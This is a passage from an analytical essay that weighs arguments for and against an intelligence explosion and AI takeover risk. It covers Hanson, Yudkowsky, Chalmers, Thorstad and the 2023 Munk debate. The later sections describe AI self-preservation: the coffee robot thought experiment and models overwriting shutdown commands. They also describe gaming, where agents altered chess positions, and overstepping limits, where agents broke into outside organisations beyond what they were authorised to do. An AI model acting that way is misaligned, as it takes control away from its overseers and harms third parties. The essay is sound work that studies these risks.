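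But much of the models' ability comes from huge amounts of human writing and computing power. In 2011 Hanson had said that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, and that masses of data were more powerful than elegant theories. That describes the next fifteen years better than ten insights and a 2 GHz processor do. Yudkowsky has written that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he argued to Hanson. In 2008 he had described a path on which researchers improve a system fairly smoothly while only partly understanding it. The system already uses so much hardware that it cannot leap ahead just by getting more. He thought this less likely than a sudden takeoff, but it is the closest of his scenarios to what happened.

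The leading companies have also stayed close together. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and their competitors adopted it. Employees change jobs, and a developer can train one model on text generated by another. Yudkowsky had expected that sharing knowledge between AIs of different designs would be very hard. At Jane Street he argued that a team willing to spend the money could keep its secrets, as America's National Security Agency does. Hanson asked why, in that case, companies don't keep more secrets.

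This is good evidence against the idea that a small project could overtake the world from a basement. It is weaker evidence about what happens once AI systems do most of the research, because by Yudkowsky's own arithmetic, no company should pull away while its AI supplies only a small part of its progress. Suppose two companies are four months apart, and the leader's AI then makes its research ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has done 40 months of research at the old pace. The companies are still four months apart, but the difference in ability is far greater. Whether that would give the leader control depends on how much leaks out, how soon other limits slow the research, and what the leader can do with its advantage in the meantime.

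### Mathematics, coding and everything else

Hanson returned to the dispute in November 2026, during a debate over whether AI progress at Anthropic had sped up. He asked whether an AI that becomes superhuman in a few subjects can then learn most other work far more easily, or whether developers must put great effort into each kind of work separately. He considers this one of the main points he and Yudkowsky have disagreed on from the start.

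Hanson compares AI to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics. Choosing the best mathematics students for important jobs might work well, because people who are good at mathematics tend to be good at learning other hard things. But the country would not get rich by selling mathematical advice, because there is little demand for it, and its skill would not carry over enough to other professions. Hanson thinks AI has advanced so fast in mathematics and coding largely because a computer can check the answers. He bets that clever people mostly have better brain hardware rather than a few general tricks for learning. If so, even an explosion of ability in these two subjects would take decades to spread through the economy.

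His evidence from employment is weak so far. He notes that programmers' total pay has not noticeably risen, although economists would expect it to if AI had made programmers much more productive. One of his readers objected that AI agents had been useful for only about a year, so companies had not yet completed a round of annual reviews and hiring plans with them. The prediction also assumes that AI makes programmers more valuable. If AI replaces them instead, their total pay could fall while far more software gets written.

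A bigger difficulty for Hanson's argument is that AI research consists largely of mathematics and coding. An AI that excelled only at these might still design a successor that learns other work quickly, and Hanson's argument holds only if this is hard. Researchers could test that before any takeoff by comparing successive models, each much better than the last at mathematics and coding. They would measure how much training each model needs to become competent at some unrelated job, such as running a warehouse or negotiating a contract. A steep fall in the amount of training would support Yudkowsky's view, while Hanson's would gain support if every job kept needing its own large effort.

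Hanson makes one exception to his reassurance, for a single AI that becomes far better than the others at the military and security uses of coding. Such an AI could upset the balance of power without being good at anything else. He thinks this is much less of a problem if many companies sell similar abilities to most customers. That would prevent one company from dominating, though it would also give more people the same abilities.

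He prefers policies that do not depend on his being right, and proposes requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance of around $100 billion per event. If insurers thought the danger was high, their premiums would halt or greatly slow development, while premiums based on low estimates would barely affect it. This could work for accidents that leave someone to make a claim and an insurer to pay it. A takeover of the world would leave neither, so an insurer would have little financial reason to care whether its chance was below 1% or above 10%.

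## Does greater intelligence build greater intelligence? Chalmers, Allen and Thorstad

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far one project could pull ahead, but neither doubted that machines able to do research would speed up progress enormously. How much they would speed it up depends on how much better each new machine would be than the one that designed it, a question I. J. Good left open in 1965. Chalmers filled this gap in 2010 by explicitly assuming that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. Superintelligence follows if this assumption holds for long enough, but the machines level off not far above us if it fails early.

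### Three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. Once there is AI, there will soon be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. Once there is AI+, there will soon be AI++ (the amplification premise).

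Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so he claims much less than Vinge or Kurzweil did. Each premise also applies only if no disaster, ban or loss of interest stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others.

Chalmers defended the equivalence premise in two ways. First, the brain appears to be a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to reproduce its workings on a computer. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. He doubted that anyone would write a human-level AI line by line, but he thought machine learning might work, and developers have since taken that route.

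The extension premise depends on how people make the first AI. Having children is a proven way to produce human-level intelligence, but nobody gets cleverer children by refining the method. Similarly, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. Developers can, however, improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. They have done this repeatedly with language models, so the extension premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010. Anyone who still rejects it has to suppose that human intelligence happens to be at a maximum, or at the exact limit of what humans can build.

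The amplification premise is Good's argument, and it rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: any increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal proportional increase in its ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people score 100 on some scale of intelligence and build a machine that scores 110. If the thesis holds, that machine can build one that scores another 10% higher, at 121, and so on. Chalmers mentions a hundred times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence, which is 10,000 on this scale. The 49th machine would pass it.

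He also considers what happens if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. The scores then never reach 122, however many machines follow. A gentler decline, in which each gain is 95% of the last, has a result somewhere between the two:

| Machine | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last | Each gain is 95% of the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2nd | 121 | 116 | 120 |
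| 5th | 161 | 121 | 154 |
| 10th | 259 | 121 | 216 |
| 20th | 673 | 121 | 346 |
| 50th | 11,739 | 121 | 603 |
| Limit | none | 121 | 704 |

Diminishing returns can therefore lead to very different outcomes. With the gentler decline, machines end up about seven times as intelligent as people, which is far less than a hundredfold but would hardly reassure someone who feared the singularity.

The proportionality thesis also leaves out how long each step takes. Forty-nine machines would take 49 years if each needed a year to design and train, and about four years if each needed a month. Chalmers expects the later steps to take less time because AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain, but this is an extra assumption.

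All these numbers depend on intelligence being a single quantity. Chalmers acknowledges that many people doubt this, and that even if they are wrong, the choice of scale matters, because growth that looks explosive on one scale may look steady on another. He therefore restates the argument without mentioning intelligence. This version requires an ability that helps its possessor build systems with more of the same ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. It also requires other abilities we care about, such as scientific reasoning, to increase as that one does.

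### The obstacles he lists

Chalmers describes three kinds of obstacle that could make his argument fail. Structural obstacles would stop intelligence from growing. There might be an upper limit close to human intelligence, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish. With correlation obstacles, programming ability would explode but the ability to do science, fight wars or make peace would not. Manifestation obstacles would prevent the ability from being used. War might break out, energy or money might run out, governments might ban the work, or an AI+ might decide that a more intelligent successor was not in its interest.

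Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit of intelligence. He replies to the correlation obstacle that a system without some ability might still be able to design another system that has it. Hanson raised the same obstacle in 2026 when he asked whether skill in mathematics and coding carries over to other work.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, yet he answers it in a few sentences. He says small differences between designers seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. He adds that even a limited gain in intelligence would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion if the machines also became much faster.

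Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, because people or machines may choose to stop. When he raised this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not prevent the development of AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

A public version of the dispute appeared in October 2011, when *MIT Technology Review* published "The Singularity Isn't Near" by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. They criticised Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. They supposed that one "might one day occur" (quoted on the web page *Existential risk from AI*), but expected it to take a very long time.

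AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's reasoning. Faster computers are not enough, because human-level AI also needs the right software. People could get that software by understanding the brain, copying a brain, or inventing something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045 because of what they called the complexity brake. Understanding the brain, they wrote, "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). They did not think copying a brain would avoid the problem. In a comparison repeated in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they said a programmer with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy could not simulate its flight without also knowing how the parts work together.

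Kurzweil held that computing power grows exponentially and that the ability to imitate the brain grows with it. A week after Allen's article, he defended this view in *Kurzweil responds* (2011) and complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book whose title he had adapted. Allen had cited only Kurzweil's 2001 essay, so the two sides were partly arguing about different texts.

The blogger Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can model systems they do not understand. In retrospect, he seems to have found the weakest point in the complexity brake. He was thinking of brain scanning, and Allen and Greaves had already answered that a scan is not enough, but his point holds for machine learning. Developers built today's language models without a detailed theory of the brain, and they still understand only part of what happens inside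 the models. Chalmers had also noted that evolution produced intelligence without understanding anything.

AI Impacts concluded that Allen's argument did not contain enough evidence to evaluate it. Even if progress is slow and there is far to go, the singularity could take 20 years or 200. The prediction for 2045 has not failed, since that year is still 19 years away. But Allen and Greaves also thought AI research was unlikely to speed up, and that now looks wrong.

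Three years earlier, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) had denied in *Singular Simplicity* that technology was accelerating at all. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb, and in those years child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen computers improve. He argued that the charts that shoot upwards after 1750 measure economic output, and that economic growth is not the same as technological progress.

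Nordmann's better argument is about extrapolation. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface, and four years later they could send 40. Enthusiasts extended the trend and predicted that such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that users had to concentrate so hard on every bit that speaking was far less tedious, and that nobody could remove this burden without learning much more about the brain. A growth curve doesn't show what limits a process, so it can't show when that limit will begin to matter.

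A reader replied under the article that past acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity, and that the main question is whether people can build an AI that improves itself. This reply defends Good's and Chalmers's arguments, but not Kurzweil's.

### Commentaries with replies

The academic discussion paired opposing views more carefully than Danaylov's two lists, published in 2012, because critics responded to a particular paper and its author had to answer objections he did not choose. That same year the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published Chalmers's paper, devoted a special issue to the singularity, and Chalmers published a reply to his critics. When a paper numbers its premises, a critic can also say which one he rejects.

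*Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues and published the same year, combines essays with commentaries by other contributors. The editors require any singularity hypothesis to name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and say what break in human history the growth will cause. This is useful because people who say they believe in the singularity may have different quantities in mind. Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore, who thought an intelligence explosion probable, set the minimum for one at 100 to 1,000 times the human level of general intelligence. Theodore Modis warned that growth which starts out exponential usually flattens.

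Many critics in this period doubted either that general intelligence is a coherent idea or that machines would soon have it. If they were right, the argument would fail whether or not the amplification premise was true. But as AI systems have improved, it has become harder to maintain that general intelligence in machines is far off. An objection to the rate of growth avoids this weakness, because a critic can accept human-level AI and still deny that an intelligence explosion would follow.

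### Thorstad's five objections

The philosopher David Thorstad takes this approach in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. But he denies that there is good reason to expect their intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours.

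Intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, and most advocates expect faster growth. Hyperbolic growth, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, reaches infinity on a definite date. In one model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad points out that in 1960 a hyperbolic model of world population predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

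His case for doubt begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. A defender can reply that growth has jumped before, as it did in Hanson's three transitions. That makes another jump less extraordinary, but none of those transitions made anyone a thousand times more intelligent, so the claim that there will be a long explosion still needs very strong evidence. Much less is needed to support a short burst, in which machines pass human level, improve themselves a few times and then slow down.

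Next, Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. An AI would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves become harder, whoever works on them.

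The best reply is that more research effort can make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Transistor counts kept doubling every two years or so from 1971 to 2014, although by the end a given amount of research achieved only an eighteenth as much. The industry kept up the pace by spending more on research, and each of the roughly 21 doublings took about 14% more effort than the one before. Thorstad rightly calls this trend unsustainable, since people cannot increase their effort for ever. But AI systems that do research add to the effort each time they improve. Whether they add enough depends on the returns to AI research, and published estimates of those returns vary widely. Thorstad also concedes that the problem may not be severe for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, so his objection counts mainly against a long intelligence explosion.

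Bottlenecks could also limit an intelligence explosion. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster without limit and one-tenth cannot go faster at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Thorstad applies this to algorithms and to hardware, which depends on mines, factories and power stations that nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. A defender can reply that a tenfold speedup would still fit ten years of progress into one, and that designers may find methods that rely less on the slow step. But a bottleneck takes effect from the beginning. If half the time spent on AI research goes on waiting for experiments to finish, infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. Bottlenecks can therefore prevent a short burst as well as a long explosion if the slow part is large enough.

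The objection from physical constraints also starts with computer chips. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, packing more of them into the same space makes circuits overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers had replied in advance that the human brain is probably nowhere near the limits set by physics, and that foreseeable supplies of energy should be enough for many generations of AI+. Physical limits may therefore determine where a long explosion ends without preventing one. A short burst could avoid the problem if it came from better software running on existing computers. Thorstad doubts that software has unlimited room for improvement either, because people have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a very long time.

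Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements.

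This objection is weaker than it looks, because of Chalmers's point about scales. The survey measured chess strength by Elo rating, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chess programs improved along such a line, overtook the world champion, and kept improving until no human could compete. But nobody has shown that better odds at chess correspond to a greater ability to design minds, and Thorstad can fairly ask his opponents which scale they mean. The objection does bear on a short burst if progress depends on computing power, because each equal step then requires several times as much computing power as the last, but it has little bearing on gains from better algorithms.

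### His verdict on Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad calls the comparison between Turing and an average person Chalmers's "observational argument", and he finds two faults in it. First, it relies on a single moment very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so sceptics can accept that returns were high in Turing's day and still expect them to fall. Second, it depends on equating intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, yet they did not design computers.

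Both criticisms are sound, and they leave the proportionality thesis without much support. But they do not show that it is false, and Chalmers claimed only that there was a case to answer. He also pointed out that the thesis has to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as superintelligence requires. A short burst would need even fewer generations. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last, eight are enough to reach twice human intelligence, and ten are enough even in the series with the gentler decline.

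In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom models the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, growth is exponential. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom supposes that doubling the system's intelligence halves the difficulty. He bases this on a history in which capacity doubles every 18 months with roughly constant effort.

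Thorstad's criticism is strongest here. Research effort on chips had to grow enormously, rather than stay constant, to keep the doublings going, and a chip's capacity is not the same as a system's intelligence. The record Bostrom relies on suggests that improvement was getting harder. His hyperbolic model might still be right, but it would need other evidence.

Bostrom also describes several ways progress might be easy. Once researchers had copied one brain, they could simplify the copy or scan other brains. They could also give an AI more hardware, or let it read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these suggestions plausible but sees no reason why any of them should lead to superintelligence. Experience with reading supports him so far. Developers have trained models on a large share of the text available online, and the models became far more capable without a sudden leap to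 superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that a single insight into software might be enough, or that a system might become good enough at general reasoning to work on itself. Thorstad replies that these suggestions merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen. The second possibility is no longer mere speculation, because AI systems now do part of the research on their successors. This shows that the feedback loop exists, but not how strong it is.

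Ruth, the reader from the earlier examples, gave an intelligence explosion and a slow climb a probability of 50% each. Thorstad's case should lead her to add a third possibility, a burst of improvement that takes machines well past human intelligence and then levels off. The burden of proof and the shortage of good ideas are reasons to move probability from the explosion to the burst. Bottlenecks and the rising price of computing power are reasons to move some of that probability on to the slow climb.

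Thorstad concludes that without the singularity hypothesis, people who warn of an existential catastrophe have more to prove. If growth is slower, rivals have time to catch up and people have time to react. If the systems are less powerful, those giving the warning have to explain how they could destroy humanity, when even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fail to do so. If the danger is distant, later generations may be better placed to deal with it. These points are strong if intelligence grows slowly, but weaker if it grows in a burst, which could be over within a few years. A burst might leave the world with millions of copies of a system several times as capable as its best researchers. That would fall short of what Chalmers calls AI++, but it could still be more than people were able to control.

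## Would a superintelligent system be dangerous? The Munk Debate of 2023

A machine several times as capable as the best researchers would be dangerous only if it, or somebody using it, did harm that nobody else could prevent. On 22 June 2023, four scientists in Toronto debated the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the Université de Montréal, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, supported it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed it. A week earlier, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) had quoted LeCun as calling such a threat "preposterously ridiculous".

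The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four just before the debate for The Hub, a Canadian news site. He took an existential threat to mean the end of human civilisation or a setback from which it could never return to its earlier course. Tegmark told him that AI could wipe people out by relentlessly pursuing a goal that conflicts with theirs, by obeying someone who wants to kill, or by outcompeting people until they are neither in control nor needed. The main dispute between the two sides is about the AI with a conflicting goal, often called rogue AI. The argument that it would be dangerous has four steps:

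1. A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.
2. Whatever its goal, it will usually do better if it stays switched on and controls more resources.
3. People do not know how to give a machine exactly the goals they intend.
4. If the machine is far abler than they are, they may be unable to correct a mistake.

### Intelligence and goals

LeCun accepts that intelligence does not determine goals. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that intelligence supplies only the means of reaching a goal. They found this reassuring because AI did not evolve. Animals evolved an instinct to survive, and intelligence helped individuals among our ancestors to dominate others, but LeCun and Zador saw no reason why AI should want to dominate anyone. They thought people would be less inclined to link intelligence with dominance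 if we had evolved from orangutans.

This argument refutes the film plot in which a machine wakes up and turns on its makers, but few of the people LeCun was answering believe in it. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an early list of objections with replies, concedes that a superintelligent machine would not be malevolent but replies, much as Anissimov does, that it could kill us without meaning to.

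Mitchell's objection is almost the opposite of LeCun's. In a 2021 debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, she argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people really mean by an incomplete instruction, according to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*. The behaviour of language models partly supports her argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

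But a machine could know what we mean and still pursue something else, just as a fraudster understands what his victims want and cheats them anyway. Its answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of what it would do during a long, unsupervised task. Mitchell's objection therefore doesn't refute this step. However, the step shows only that a dangerous goal is possible, not how likely developers are to produce one.

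### Fetching the coffee

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed when LeCun posted his essay on Facebook. Russell described a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a person will switch it off on the way. If the robot leaves him alone, it succeeds 95% of the time. If it presses a button that disables him, it always succeeds, so pressing the button is the best plan, even if the chance of being switched off is only one in a million. The robot doesn't need to hate him or have a survival instinct to do this, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

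Zador objected that attacking people is risky, since they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button carries a 20% chance of destruction, the robot is better off accepting the 5% chance of being switched off. Russell answered that his claim was about his own example, which involved no such risk. Both men were right, but Zador's reassurance holds only while people can retaliate, and a more capable robot would be at less risk. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could simply put a force field around its off switch, and Russell replied that this was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

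LeCun's main answer was that designers would include safeguards, just as carmakers include brakes. In the example, they could subtract points for disabling a person, and any penalty that outweighed the five-point gain in the robot's chance of success would be enough. The robot would then leave the button alone, although it might still lock the door behind it. LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a single errand, but a company would probably give a superintelligent system work that never ends, such as running a business.

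Alexander Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, later complained that everyone in the exchange had missed the real question. He said they should have debated how likely it is, given the goals an AI will probably have, that seeking power is its best plan or that it learns to seek power.

Thorstad separates three easily confused claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it until they have permanently disempowered humanity. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for danger depends on the third claim, but its defenders have mostly shown only that power is useful.

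In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "an element of truth" in the idea that agents with different goals will seek power. He doubts that this idea predicts much, because we often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power until we know what the agent wants. But he thinks the idea predicts better for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. It may therefore be most reliable for the systems that could do the most damage.

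Researchers have looked for such behaviour in existing models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents played against a powerful chess program and occasionally altered the position of the pieces, especially after being told that they could not win by normal play. In another, models were solving a series of maths problems when they were told to shut themselves down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to. These models behaved somewhat like the coffee robot, but the experiments do not show that they wanted power for any purpose beyond the task. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats the tendency as conditional, so researchers still have to find out when it appears and how strong it is.

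### Giving a machine the right goal

Bengio told Griffiths that it is very hard to ask a machine to do what we intend. Thorstad, who doubts that the problem is catastrophic, illustrates two ways it can go wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing. One program, rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomato plants it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Or developers may reward the right thing, but the program learns a goal that works only in training. Another program learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

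Thorstad objects that these programs were very simple, and he expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied conditions. Many errors would also be harmless. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. An error would lead to catastrophe only if it were so large that the system would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goals.

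Russell and LeCun argued over a real case, Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, which he saw as an ordinary correction of a bad objective. Russell replied that the case proved his point, because capable engineers had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. The case supports both of them, since the engineers made the mistake but were able to correct it because the software could not resist.

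LeCun then proposed some common ground. Nobody can foresee all the effects of an objective, he wrote, so people must be able to change it and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. The remaining disagreement, he said, was about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity with an objective people can't change. This is a useful disagreement to focus on, because the coffee robot has the same reason to stop people from changing its goal as it has to stop them from switching it off.

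Bengio suspected they also differed about how much risk is tolerable. Perhaps LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem and Russell would not. The remaining 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average.

LeCun's confidence depended on AI moving beyond large language models, which he called "intrinsically unsafe" in his interview with The Hub. He said they would still be unsafe if developers could reach human-level intelligence by making them bigger. He did not believe that developers could, and he bet that more controllable designs would replace such models within five years. The bet runs until mid-2028, but in the autumn of 2026 the leading systems are still built on language models. If these systems reach human-level intelligence before anyone replaces them, LeCun's opinion of language models will support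 Bengio's side.

### Correcting a mistake

LeCun compared worrying about superintelligence in 2023 to demanding safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had built one. He expected engineers to begin with systems much less intelligent than people, run them on computers they could switch off, and improve them gradually. If they could not make the systems safe, they would stop, as governments had stopped work on nuclear-powered cars and rockets.

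Tegmark answered that developers had already ignored the obvious precautions. For years people had warned them not to connect powerful systems to the internet or teach them to write code, but commercial pressure had led them to do both. He added that governments began to regulate medicines strictly only after some had killed many people.

Gradual improvement is still valuable if weak and strong systems have similar faults. But their faults may differ, because a system too weak to escape control has a reason to behave well whatever its goals. Tests would then be least informative about the strongest systems, which most need testing.

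LeCun also proposed a second AI built solely to neutralise the first. He thought it would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. As Bengio understood it, Russell's view was that these guard AIs could also have the wrong goals, and that they would be armed. The plan also requires the guards to notice the danger in time.

The economist Joshua Gans, who attended the debate, found all four speakers too superficial to be convincing. In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, he offers an argument that none of them made. Like us, a machine can't be sure that a more intelligent successor it builds will share its goals. It might therefore stop improving itself, or improve slowly enough to give people time to react. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine would rush into self-improvement. But it might be as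 hasty as the companies that built it, or learn how to align its successors before we do. It could also gain a great deal of power without any successor, by running more copies of itself.

### The audience's vote

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, 33% disagreed, and 92% said they might change their minds. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) reports that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. The video gives the result as 61% to 39%, but the final count was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, even though nearly two-thirds of the voters still agreed with their opponents. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* puts the gain at four points, and rounding may explain the difference.

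Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, which does not follow from the swing. In an audience of 1,000, the same swing could mean that 30 people abandoned the motion and nobody adopted it, or that 200 abandoned it and 170 adopted it.

Perhaps nobody changed their mind. If half of the sceptics answered the email but only 44% of the others did, the result would have been 64% to 36% with every opinion unchanged. The number of replies is also unknown. If the replies had come from 500 people chosen at random from a large audience, chance alone could have moved the result by about four points in either direction.

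Even a larger and more reliable swing would not have shown which argument persuaded the audience, because LeCun and Mitchell disagreed with each other. LeCun expected superhuman AI but thought engineers would keep it under control, while Mitchell thought it was a long way off. Evidence that it was close would undermine Mitchell's case but leave most of LeCun's intact.

### The argument in 2026

Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in the debate about local takeoff, made the argument in its starkest form in 2025. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares wrote that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so training gives the systems drives that nobody chose. They compared training to natural selection, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. The book also argues that humanity would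 have to get a superintelligence right the first time, because nobody would survive a failure.

The philosopher William MacAskill replied that developers, unlike evolution, can test a system in a wide range of artificial situations and shape its rewards in detail. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that its argument about having only one chance depends on a sudden leap in ability, which the book hardly defends. Both criticisms are fair. The comparison with evolution shows that training can produce unexpected drives, but not that it always will or that the drives will be lethal, which is the same gap that Thorstad found.

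Since then, AI companies have disclosed several cases in which their agents went beyond what people had authorised. Mitchell gave a good reason to read such reports carefully. In 2023, newspapers reported that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA and had lied to him. Mitchell looked into it and found that GPT-4 could not use the web. A person had suggested hiring a worker and typed everything in.

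The incidents of 2026 are harder to dismiss. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated from one another. It judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. This supports the step about survival and resources, because the agents gained unauthorized access to pursue a modest goal. But they were being tested on hacking, and nothing in METR's finding suggests that they wanted lasting power over people.

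The incident is also relevant to whether people can correct mistakes. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, on 20 July, according to the company's technical report. People then moved to contain the agents. The incident therefore shows that oversight can be slow, but it does not show whether a more capable system could escape oversight permanently.

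At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had misconfigured. This is evidence that developers struggle to set limits for their systems. It is weaker evidence about the models' goals, because the misconfiguration was partly to blame.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulation, with some of its safeguards switched off. According to *The Next Web*, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for an earlier, less capable model. This result counts against Thorstad's expectation that such errors become rarer as systems improve, though two models and one kind of test can't establish a trend.

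In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is good evidence for the step about instilling goals, since one of the world's richest AI companies had tried and failed to keep a model within its limits. It doesn't prove that the fault is permanent or that the model had an ambition of its own, since a system may exceed its authority only to finish an assigned task. The decision also supports LeCun, who had predicted that engineers would hold back a system they could not make safe. But it covers one model at one company, and a competitor with a similar model might decide differently.

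### Dangers without a hostile machine

An intelligence explosion could end badly even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list dangers that would remain after alignment was solved, including a takeover by the people who control the superintelligence, new weapons of mass destruction, and a rapid succession of decisions that are hard to reverse. They reject the common view that everything depends on alignment, with people either losing control permanently or using obedient machines to solve all their other problems.

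In their 2019 essay, LeCun and Zador wrote that, at worst, armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but would remain under human command. They meant this as an argument against fearing a robot takeover, and it works as one, but it would reassure few people about the war.

LeCun argued that misuse could be countered because good people are more numerous and better funded than bad ones, so they will have more powerful AI. Mitchell thought misuse was the only plausible way AI could become an existential threat, but she trusted the many layers of society and its institutions to cope. Their arguments are stronger for spam or propaganda, where defence is often about as easy as attack, than for engineered viruses, where, as Chan and colleagues noted, vaccination lags behind.

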